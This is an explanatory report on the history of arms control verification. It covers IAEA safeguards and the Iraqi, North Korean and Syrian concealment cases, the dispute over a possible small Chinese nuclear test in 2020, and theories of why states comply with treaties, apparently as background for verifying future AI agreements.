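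But the lawful American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 may have led to the loss of more limits than the illegal Soviet radar did. The day after it took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. START II was already in trouble and had never entered into force, so the American withdrawal was not the only cause of its failure. Putin did not begin a rapid build-up, and in May 2002 he and Bush signed a short treaty that limited deployed warheads but contained no inspections of its own.

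The effect on Russian planning appeared in 2018, when Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a missile with a nuclear-powered engine, as an answer to American missile defences. The Foreign Ministry's statement on the end of New START again listed those defences among Russia's reasons for suspending the treaty in 2023. They were a convenient reason, since Putin's main demand that year had concerned Ukraine, but Russia had already complained about the defences before it signed the treaty in 2010.

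## Hidden nuclear and chemical programmes and the reform of inspections, 1991 onward

The missile treaties let two rivals inspect each other. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, covers almost every state, so a permanent international staff does the inspecting. The treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers, and the other members promise never to make nuclear weapons. They may still use nuclear energy, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna inspects them to make sure they do not turn their uranium or plutonium into bombs. These inspections are known as safeguards.

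### Counting what states declared

Under the standard agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, each state gives the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors then audit the list, much as accountants audit a warehouse. For each facility they calculate

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

Inspectors measure samples, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. If the measured amount of material falls short of the recorded amount by much more than the likely measurement error, somebody may have removed material.

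This calculation tests whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that everything on the list is where the state says it is, but not whether it is complete, meaning that the state has left nothing off. Uranium that a state never reported does not enter the calculation, so the accounts can balance even while a secret plant operates nearby.

The IAEA had more authority than it used. The negotiators of the standard agreement had rejected a proposal to limit inspections to material that the state declared, and the agreement let the agency request a "special inspection" elsewhere. But for twenty years its inspectors looked almost entirely at declared material, one facility at a time.

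### How Iraq passed its inspections

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad, twice a year. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), the declared reactors, laboratory and store occupied little more than a quarter of the site. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series by the American laboratory PNNL, senior inspector Demetrius Perricos recalled that inspectors visited only two or three facilities, under heavy escort. Iraq had built earth banks 30 to 40 metres high to protect against air attack, and these hid the rest of the site.

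Israel had bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha in June 1981 because it believed Iraq wanted a nuclear weapon. Two IAEA inspectors visited that November and found the inspection satisfactory. Gruemm, who headed the agency's safeguards department, wrote that inspectors should not speculate about a state's intentions.

Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235, from 0.7 per cent to the roughly 90 per cent suitable for a bomb. Its main method used calutrons, machines that the United States had built during the Second World War and later abandoned. A calutron fires electrically charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 atoms curve more tightly than the others, so a collector in the right place can catch them separately. Iraq researched the method at Tuwaitha and built a plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad.

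Kelley, an American weapons engineer who inspected Iraq for the IAEA, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that the United States had extensive intelligence on an Iraqi weapons programme. American aircraft bombed a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim on the third night of the 1991 Gulf War. The Americans knew that the plant also produced uranium, but the IAEA did not.

### What inspectors found after the war

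After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Like Germany after 1919, Iraq had to let inspectors go anywhere. The IAEA handled nuclear matters, and the new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled the rest.

Iraq's first declaration, on 18 April 1991, denied having any material usable in nuclear weapons. Its second, nine days later, listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and the plant at Al Qaim. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it left out the calutron plants and the sites for developing a bomb.

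The first inspectors arrived in May and soon traced most of the declared nuclear material. Iraqi staff had moved the used reactor fuel during the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland, and they showed the inspectors where. The IAEA's earlier accounts of the declared material had therefore been accurate. But Iraqi officials admitted in 1995 that after invading Kuwait they had begun a crash project, interrupted by the war, to extract enough uranium for one bomb from this same fuel.

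The secret programme was much harder to trace. Iraqis had stripped the suspect buildings, and Thorne reports signs that they had damaged some of them further after the air raids. At Tarmiya, which Iraq said made transformers, the inspectors noticed that the electricity supply was far too large for that. A veteran of the American wartime programme later identified from their photographs one building for enriching uranium to about 5 per cent and another for enriching it further.

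Satellite photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which were calutron magnets, near Tuwaitha just after the first team had left. In June a second team followed the magnets to a military camp, but guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the magnets were gone. The inspectors later arrived at another camp without warning. While some argued at the gate, two climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Others chased it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment.

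On 7 July, facing a threat of stronger sanctions, Iraq admitted working on three methods of enriching uranium. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. In September American intelligence led the inspectors to two offices in Baghdad, where they seized papers on bomb design. Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for four days before letting them leave with the documents.

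Even then Iraq hid the site of its work on centrifuges, another way to enrich uranium. It maintained that the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, but in 1995 the IAEA confirmed its long-standing suspicion that the real site was in Rashdiya, a suburb of Baghdad.

### Iraq's biological weapons

Iraq also denied ever having an offensive biological programme and said its factory at Al Hakam made protein for animal feed. According to CBW Events, an internal report on a 1994 inspection concluded that the factory could not be used to make biological weapons, which infuriated some of the inspectors and UNSCOM's analysts.

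That autumn UNSCOM analysts tallied the equipment and growth media (food for bacteria) that Iraq had acquired, using information from other governments as well as Iraq's own statements. Iraq could not account for all of it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this review strengthened the suspicion that Al Hakam had made biological weapons. Inspectors then interviewed more than 50 Iraqis. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted producing large quantities of anthrax and botulinum toxin.

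UNSCOM used ordinary accounting to compare Iraq's own list with foreign records of what Iraq had bought. Because Iraq did not control the foreign records, the inspectors could see that something was missing before they knew where it was.

Iraq still had not disclosed that it had put the germs into weapons. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq then handed over a large quantity of documents. In October UNSCOM's chairman reported that Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads and deployed them for use, according to *Information on biological weapons programme reported hidden*. UNSCOM could never confirm that Iraq's account was complete. In January 1999 the United Nations reported that it still had no firm basis for calculating what Iraq had made and destroyed.

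### The Additional Protocol

Iraq's secret programme embarrassed the IAEA, whose members decided it had to look for undeclared as well as declared activity. The agency's director general, Hans Blix, argued that inspectors could not search a whole country blindly and needed outside information, including intelligence from governments. He recognised that a government might supply false leads for its own purposes, but thought ignoring all such information would be worse.

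The agency started some reforms under its existing powers and in May 1997 approved a model for a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to sign. It made three main changes:

- States declare much more, including uranium mines, enrichment research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site.
- Inspectors can visit undeclared places to resolve a question, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting.
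- They can take environmental samples at those places, by wiping surfaces to collect microscopic particles.

Sampling works because a plant that handles uranium usually sheds tiny amounts of it, and a laboratory can measure how enriched a single particle is. Samples can also mislead inspectors. Kelley reports that samples from Iraq picked up contamination at the IAEA and led to false accusations. In South Africa, inspectors found highly enriched uranium at an explosives test site, but it had come from a workshop that handled two kinds of uranium.

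With these powers, inspectors would probably have caught the work at Tuwaitha, because Iraq would have had to declare the buildings behind the earth banks and open them at short notice. Tarmiya would have been harder to find because it was far from any declared nuclear site, and somebody would first have had to tell the IAEA to look there.

South Korea's protocol took effect in February 2004. That August its government disclosed that scientists had enriched a small amount of uranium with lasers in 2000, and it also acknowledged separating a little plutonium in the early 1980s. Environmental samples had already led the IAEA to ask about the plutonium. The IAEA's governing board expressed concern but did not report South Korea to the Security Council, although *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* treats such breaches as effectively non-compliance. Because the amounts were tiny and the government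 cooperated, the case is weak evidence of how the protocol would work against a determined cheat.

Intelligence agencies uncovered Libya's secret nuclear programme. Libya had no Additional Protocol in force and was buying centrifuge technology from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Western agencies knew a lot about these purchases, and in 2003 Libya agreed to give up the programme. Kelley attributes the decision to the invasion of Iraq and the programme's lack of progress. The IAEA began its investigation with information from the US and British governments. The discovery that the network had also sold Libya drawings for a bomb surprised everyone, including the Western agencies.

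Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major inspection failure in states that accepted the Additional Protocol, whereas the earlier system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. This record is encouraging, but a state with a secret programme has a good reason not to sign the protocol.

### North Korea's way out

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium and said its scientists had separated it from damaged reactor fuel in a single campaign in 1990.

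The IAEA could check the date. Plutonium contains some plutonium-241, which decays into another element, americium-241, with a half-life of 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, and new americium then builds up at a known rate. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is about

2^(t/14.3) − 1,

which comes to 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. If the North Koreans had separated all the plutonium in 1990, their samples should all have given that date. They pointed instead to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted.

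American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from this work. The IAEA asked to inspect them, and on 25 February 1993 its board called access "essential and urgent". North Korea said they were military sites. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

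Under an October 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. It did not have to let inspectors examine the waste sites until the new reactors were well advanced, so nobody established how much plutonium it had made. The deal broke down in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. On 10 January 2003 it withdrew from the NPT, claiming it needed to give only one more day's notice. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

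The inspectors had detected the false declaration within months through good chemical analysis of a small amount of material. But the dispute over special inspections showed how little the IAEA could do if a state refused one. Kelley counts only two special inspections, in North Korea and a minor case in Romania in 1992, and thinks the agency has in practice forfeited the power to demand them. The IAEA now prefers informal "transparency visits", which a government can present as voluntary.

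### The chemical weapons ban and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans possessing chemical weapons and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. States declare any weapons and destroy them while inspectors watch. They also declare civilian plants that make or use certain chemicals, and inspectors visit these plants routinely. Like the ban on biological weapons, the convention defines violations by purpose, so it allows chlorine for purifying drinking water but not as a weapon.

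Any member can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The host cannot refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The host may still delay entry to the site for up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country, and can limit what they see to protect secrets.

No state has ever used this right to demand a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that governments do not demand one when a great power protects the suspect. An accuser may also have to reveal its intelligence sources, which Washington was unwilling to do in its missile disputes with Moscow.

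Syria was the hardest test of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It joined in September 2013 to avert American airstrikes after a sarin attack in Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. The United States and Russia, Syria's ally, both pressed it to disarm. Other states destroyed all of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals that Syria shipped out, and inspectors confirmed that all 27 declared production facilities had been destroyed.

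OPCW specialists compared Syria's chemical weapons declaration with samples, documents and interviews and kept finding gaps. According to the Syrian Network for Human Rights, Syria had amended the declaration 20 times by October 2024. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 serious questions since 2014, of which the organisation had resolved only seven.

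Meanwhile Syria continued to use chemical weapons. Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, lists a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and a chlorine attack on Douma in 2018. The United States responded to both with airstrikes. In 2020 the OPCW gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the places where it had prepared three attacks in March 2017. After Syria did nothing, the other members suspended some of its rights in the organisation in April 2021.

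A challenge inspection might not have added much, since the OPCW already had special teams investigating Syria's declaration and the attacks. These teams could not search freely in a country whose government was hiding weapons and fighting a civil war.

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the OPCW's inspectors to look further. The old government had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information on more than 100 others. In May 2026 its team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 bombs like those used in 2017 and 25 munitions like those fired at Ghouta, according to the news site Arab 48. UN News' *Syria* (2026) reported that Russia's delegate told the Security Council the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly.

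### Why completeness is harder to check

An inspector can check whether a declaration is correct by choosing items from it at random. There is no list of what a state has left out, such as a calutron plant, a cache of bombs or an undeclared data centre. To find these, inspectors have to look for inconsistencies, as they did with North Korea's plutonium and Iraq's growth media, or wait for a tip.

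Many tips are wrong, but inspectors still have to follow them up. According to Kelley, the IAEA sent a dam expert to a construction site near Mosul that was rumoured to conceal nuclear work, and sent French military divers into the Tigris to look for the cooling pipes of a supposed underground reactor. Neither search found anything, and each ruled out only one possible hiding place.

Syria's longer list of suspect sites has the same limitation. By May 2026 the OPCW had visited just over 20 of them. If one more cache were equally likely to be at any of 100 sites, inspectors who visited 20 would miss it 80 per cent of the time. Nobody knows whether the list includes every site.

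Full cooperation helps inspectors, but verification can still take many years. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s, took them apart, joined the NPT in 1991 and invited inspectors to go wherever they liked. By 1995 the IAEA had confirmed that South Africa's initial report was correct, but it did not formally conclude that all of the country's nuclear material was accounted for and in peaceful use until 2010.

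Iraq was in a worse position because it had lied so often. By December 1998 the IAEA had no major nuclear disarmament issues left there, but its list of remaining concerns, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, included a lack of evidence that Iraq had given up its nuclear programme for good. It is hard to imagine what evidence could have proved that. Inspectors returned in late 2002 and found no sign of a revived programme. None existed, but the United States and its allies still invaded in March 2003.

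By June 2026, Syria's new government had given the OPCW more than 60,000 pages of documents. But 75 undeclared cylinders had vanished from a site near Aleppo, and Israeli airstrikes had hit known chemical weapons sites after Assad fell. In November the OPCW's director-general praised Syria's cooperation in destroying the weapons, according to the Syrian state news agency (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, had said in May that he did not believe his country could ever produce a completely accurate declaration.

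## The comprehensive test ban and the dispute over very small tests, 1996 to 2026

The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in 1990 and the United States in 1992. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. It prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" everywhere, including underground. In principle, a total ban is easier to check than the old limit of 150 kilotons, because any nuclear explosion is a violation and nobody has to measure its yield.

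Governments now argue about explosions so small that seismologists cannot tell whether they were nuclear. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test in 2020. Nobody can send inspectors to check, because the treaty has never entered into force.

### Why the treaty is not in force

Diplomats negotiated the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. The talks began in January 1994. They ended in August 1996 without consensus, as Xanthe Hall (2026) recounts in *30 years later*. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which approved it that September.

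The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. These are the countries that had nuclear weapons or the potential to make them. According to Kommersant, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified by November 2026, but only 35 of the 44 had ratified. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

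The rule protected each nuclear power from being bound while a rival was not, but it also gave each of the 44 states a veto. The US Senate voted against the treaty in 1999, and other holdouts have since been able to cite the US failure to ratify as a reason for not ratifying themselves.

Once the treaty is in force, a member will be able to request an on-site inspection of a suspicious event, but at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council will have to approve it (a "green light" rule). Until then, the treaty's provisional organisation in Vienna can only rehearse inspections. In November 2026 it sent about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment to Namibia to investigate an imaginary test, with one team playing the inspectors and another the inspected state. Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026) lists only two earlier exercises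 on this scale, in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

### The monitoring network

The organisation already runs most of the treaty's monitoring network. By February 2026 it had certified 307 of the 337 planned facilities. The network uses seismometers to detect underground explosions, underwater microphones for explosions at sea, and infrasound detectors for the very low-pitched sound of a blast in the air. Other stations and laboratories test for radioactive particles and gases. Russia hosts 32 of the facilities and still sends their data to Vienna. It completed the last one in December 2023, a month after withdrawing its ratification.

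The network detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. But North Korea announced those tests and made no known attempt to muffle them, so this record is weaker evidence of how well the network would detect tests that a state tried to hide.

The organisation has described the network's limits inconsistently. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2025) claimed that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". Just over three months later, Floyd put the detection threshold at about 500 tons of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

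The second statement is more accurate, though 500 tons is not a sharp limit. Near an old test site, seismologists can compare a new signal with recordings of past explosions. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2020 report from Lawrence Livermore's Center for Global Security Research, which suggested that this comparison could reveal an underground explosion of a few tons. Setting off the explosion in a large cavity, a technique called decoupling, makes detection harder.

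### What counts as an explosion

The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the five recognised nuclear powers all understand it to ban any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, a standard officials call "zero yield".

In a chain reaction, neutrons from one splitting atom split others. Let k be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. After n steps, one fission has led to about

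k^n

fissions in the latest step. If k is 0.9, the number after 50 steps is 0.005 and the reaction has died out. If k is 1.1, the number is 117 and growing. Scientists call the first kind of experiment subcritical and the second supercritical. The nuclear powers regard subcritical experiments, which use chemical explosives to squeeze plutonium, as legal, and the United States conducts them in tunnels in Nevada.

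A supercritical reaction can stop so early that it releases less energy than the chemical explosive around it. A distant seismometer could not distinguish such an experiment from a legal one. Arms Control Wonk (2009) reports that American intelligence analysts disagreed in 2001 over whether China was preparing low-yield or subcritical tests at Lop Nur, its test site in Xinjiang.

Some governments may also interpret the ban differently. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert quoted in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests*, thinks China and Russia may consider small chain reactions lawful. Washington was already accusing Russia of supercritical tests before it accused China. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, denies that Russia has tested and says only that subcritical experiments were never forbidden, which is also the American position. If governments do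 share an understanding, it would have been worth writing into the treaty, because a government can quietly abandon an unwritten understanding without contradicting the text.

### The signal of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, a day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, accused China at the Conference on Disarmament of conducting nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and of preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said that China had used decoupling to hide its activities because it "recognized these tests violate test ban commitments". If China did recognize this, it was not relying on a looser definition of an explosion.

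Floyd replied the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the date of the alleged test. On 17 February DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded a signal of magnitude 2.75 at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time. He called it "entirely not consistent with an earthquake", according to TASS's *US Department of State claims that Russia, China conducted nuclear tests*.

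Floyd (2026) then confirmed that the network had picked up two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at about that time. They were far below 500 tons, and he said the data alone could not establish their cause.

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that specialises in detecting nuclear tests, also found a weak signal. The signal's compressional waves (P waves) were strong relative to its shear waves, which move the rock sideways. Explosions typically produce this pattern, but NORSAR warned that an earthquake can look similar when only one good station has recorded it. The foundation could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

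Other researchers had found no sign of an event. Lewis checked public seismic data, and Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite imagery analysis*, checked several geological databases for events at Lop Nur. Satellite photographs of the site, which they also studied, neither supported nor disproved the charge.

Ordinary catalogues leave out most small events, so the failure to find this one in them means little. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, estimates that the treaty organisation's reviewed bulletin for this region is complete only down to about magnitude 4. He searched the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020 again for signals resembling those of past events nearby. The bulletin listed one event in the area over those three days, more than an hour after the alleged test and hundreds of kilometres away. Kitov's program found 30, though no analyst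 had reviewed them. Most happened during working hours, which suggests mining and other industry.

China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

### What the evidence can show

The ground near Lop Nur almost certainly shook that day, and the cause may well have been an explosion. But analysts cannot tell from a seismic signal whether an explosion was chemical or nuclear, and a mine blast could produce the same pattern.

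The size is equally uncertain. Murphy's constants for the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, which also lies on hard rock, give a rough idea:

log10(Y) = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 = −2.27, so Y is about 0.005 kilotons, or 5 tons.

These constants come from a different site and from explosions thousands of times larger, so the true yield could easily be several times higher or lower. If the explosion was decoupled, the yield would be much larger. Decoupling reduces apparent yield by a factor of 70 in salt but only 20 to 40 in rock, according to a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences that Liang summarises. China's known tests at Lop Nur were in granite or other rock.

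| Assumption | Yield implied by magnitude 2.75 |
| --- | --- |
| No cavity | about 5 tons |
| Cavity in rock | about 100 to 200 tons |
| Cavity in salt | about 400 tons |

The signal could therefore have come from either a small quarry blast or a hidden nuclear test of militarily useful size. Yeaw said it was "impossible" to tell the size from the seismic data, according to a press report that Jewish World Review reprinted, but he thought it obvious that the test had been supercritical. He would need other intelligence to support that conclusion, because seismology cannot, and he declined to tell NPR whether the government had any.

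China's conduct gives some reason for suspicion. It has expanded Lop Nur in recent years, and PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* notes that the State Department complained in 2020 that China was blocking data from its monitoring stations. But a state might do both while conducting only subcritical experiments. The American government's record of accusations doesn't settle the question either, since it was probably wrong about large Soviet tests in the 1980s and right about Soviet germ weapons.

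A prompt inspection could have helped, because an underground nuclear explosion produces radioactive xenon and argon that can seep to the surface. The most useful isotopes have half-lives of 5 and 35 days, so inspectors would have had to arrive within weeks or months. By the time DiNanno spoke, more than five years later, the gases had decayed.

Inspectors would also have needed to know where to look. The treaty limits the inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres, with no two points more than 50 kilometres apart. The two positions Floyd gave are about 59 kilometres apart, so a single inspection could not have covered both.

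### The moratorium in 2026

The treaty has not entered into force, so national promises restrain testing instead. When Russia withdrew its ratification, it said it was only matching the American position and would not test unless the United States did.

At the end of October 2025 President Trump ordered the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests warheads. Trump might therefore have meant missiles. The Russian defence minister proposed starting preparations at once for full-scale tests in the Arctic, but President Putin asked only for recommendations on whether to do so. In March 2026 Lavrov said that Washington had still not explained the order.

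On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel. According to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*, an agency official said in October that staff had prepared a very large cavity about 300 metres down to imitate a decoupled nuclear test. They also released radioactive tracers, according to KTNV's *Nevada test site experiment develops tools to counter 'decoupled' nuclear blasts*, which does not give their purpose. The experiment was lawful and should help seismologists recognise muffled explosions. It also posed a verification problem for foreign governments, which had no inspectors there and had to take the American word that the explosive was not nuclear.

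Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's ambassador to international organisations in Vienna, said on 15 November that it would be too optimistic to rule out a return to testing, and that Russia would respond if the United States or anyone else tested. Floyd warned of a "domino effect" in a Kommersant interview published the next day. By then, no state had carried out an acknowledged nuclear explosion since North Korea's in September 2017, the longest gap since the first atomic bomb in 1945.

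The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their test sites without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. Campaigners proposed this as early as 2005, when some governments dismissed it as premature. Soviet and American scientists also had no treaty in force when they measured each other's explosions in 1988.

### Do breaches matter if nobody can see them?

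Yeaw concludes that if very small tests can go undetected, the treaty is "basically a fig leaf". He has a point about fairness, because if China tests at yields of hundreds of tons while the United States keeps to zero yield, American weapons scientists are giving up tests that their Chinese counterparts still run.

But small tests are a minor part of what the treaty forbids. China's tests from 1990 to 1996 had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5, according to RCTWG (2026), a column by a seismologist, and the network would easily detect explosions of that size today. China has conducted 45 known tests and the United States more than 1,000, so China has more to learn from each new full-scale test, yet it has apparently gone without them for thirty years. A limit that stops full-scale tests is valuable even if it fails to stop some very small ones.

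Defenders of the treaty sometimes go too far the other way and argue that a test too small to detect is too small to matter. The sensitivity of seismometers sets the first threshold and the physics of weapons sets the second, and there is no reason for them to coincide. The National Academies' report listed what a state could learn from undetected tests:

| Yield | Possible use |
| --- | --- |
| Barely supercritical | Safety tests, checking computer models, confirming some simple fission designs |
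| Under 100 tons | Safety tests, developing simple low-yield fission weapons |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Improving implosion designs, proving compact weapons |

A test in a rock cavity could fall in the last row and still look like an explosion of 5 or 10 tons. China might want such tests. American intelligence expects China's arsenal to grow from the low 200s in 2019 to 1,000 deployed weapons by 2030. Lewis says the Pentagon also suspects China of wanting smaller warheads.

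Hiding a test is risky, though, and the risk rises with yield. The National Academies thought uncertainty about how much a cavity would muffle the signal would be a serious technical problem. Gas can escape through cracks in hard rock. A bomb can also exceed its predicted yield, and even a safety test that went wrong might reach a few hundred tons. A cautious government would therefore keep its hidden tests well below the size that might be detected, and learn less from them. It could not repeat them freely either, because seismologists could use the recording of one test to recognise the next. The military gain from tests like the alleged one is probably real but modest.

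A breach of little military value can still end a limit for political reasons. The Krasnoyarsk radar gave the Soviet Union little military advantage, yet the United States held up a treaty on long-range missiles until Moscow agreed in 1989 to dismantle the radar. Trump has already used alleged foreign tests to justify his own testing order. If the United States answered a suspected hundred-ton test with open nuclear explosions, China would be free to resume the full-scale tests it gave up in 1996.

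## Why some limits held: explanations tested against the record

A limit's legal force evidently does not determine whether states keep to it. China has apparently carried out no full-scale nuclear test for thirty years, although the treaty against testing is not in force. The Soviet Union was legally bound by the ban on biological weapons and broke it the whole time it was a member. Lamberth and Scharre reached the same view after comparing many kinds of weapon, and noted that informal understandings have sometimes worked where treaties failed.

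Scholars have proposed several other explanations since 1961. Most fit some cases well and others badly.

### What happens after detection

Iklé's *After Detection* (1961) argued that detection deters cheating only if serious consequences follow. Governments have often done very little. Russia faced no serious penalty for the Soviet germ weapons programme, and the United States responded to Russia's 9M729 missile with five years of meetings. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, considers this typical. It argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect negotiations, and that it keeps observing agreements its opponents have abandoned. The quiet protest of May 1990 over germ weapons fits this view quite well. But the United States also held up a missile treaty over the Krasnoyarsk radar, and for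 most of the 1980s it accused the Soviet Union of nuclear test violations that probably never happened.

Many limits survived, though most should have collapsed if they depended on punishment. One reason is that a state caught cheating may lose the treaty itself. Even a response that only restores the military balance therefore hurts a state that wanted the treaty. It does not hurt a state that never wanted it, as may have been the case with Russia and the INF Treaty.

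Evidence from wartime supports this. James Morrow studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. As Lamberth and Scharre report, he found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and that states seldom showed restraint alone. Democracies were somewhat more likely to keep complying after an opponent stopped. However, the fear of retaliation in kind is probably stronger in war than in peace, because a state that suffers a gas attack knows about it at once.

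### Honest mistakes and easy promises

Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force, doubted that calculated cheating was the main problem. In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that apparent violations very often occur because a treaty is ambiguous, a government lacks the means to carry it out, or circumstances change. They therefore recommended consultation, technical help and more openness, and argued that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance. They admitted that nobody can measure how well states comply with treaties in general, and treated a tendency to comply as a useful starting assumption that evidence could not prove or disprove.

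The explanation that states breach arms limits unintentionally fits many disputes, but not the violations that mattered most. The SALT I negotiators never agreed on what made a missile "heavy". Underground nuclear tests leaked radioactive debris by accident, and naval architects could not predict a cruiser's weight exactly. Private talks between the superpowers settled several complaints of this sort. Other violations were plainly deliberate. Biopreparat gave each of its institutes two cover stories, and Iraq removed its calutron magnets while guards kept the inspectors waiting outside. One programme like these may harm a treaty more than many honest misunderstandings.

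Chayes and Chayes also argued that likely discovery reduces the benefit of deliberate cheating, even if nobody punishes it. This is plausible for a weapon whose value depends on surprise.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) gave the main reply. They accepted that compliance was generally good but thought it proved much less than it seemed to. They drew an analogy with a school district that cuts its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 per cent. A school board member attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, hears few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that her own orchestras switched to easier music.

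States choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. This creates a selection problem when compliance with existing treaties is used to predict compliance with new ones. Suppose governments could sign any of 100 treaties. Eighty require little, and states would keep 95 per cent of these. The other twenty are demanding, and states would keep only 40 per cent. If governments sign only the easy ones, an observer will find 95 per cent compliance and will be badly wrong to expect the same from a demanding treaty.

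Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. As the agreed cut gets bigger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the example's assumptions and do not come from a real treaty. The general lesson is that a much more demanding agreement may need much stronger enforcement than existing ones have.

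Some evidence suggests that most treaties are undemanding. The United States made more than 10,000 treaties and other international agreements between 1789 and 1979. Robert Keohane surveyed two centuries of American foreign relations and identified only forty interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply (cited in Chayes and Chayes). Some famous arms limits also demanded little. SALT I froze missile launchers near the numbers each side already had or was building, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed underground testing.

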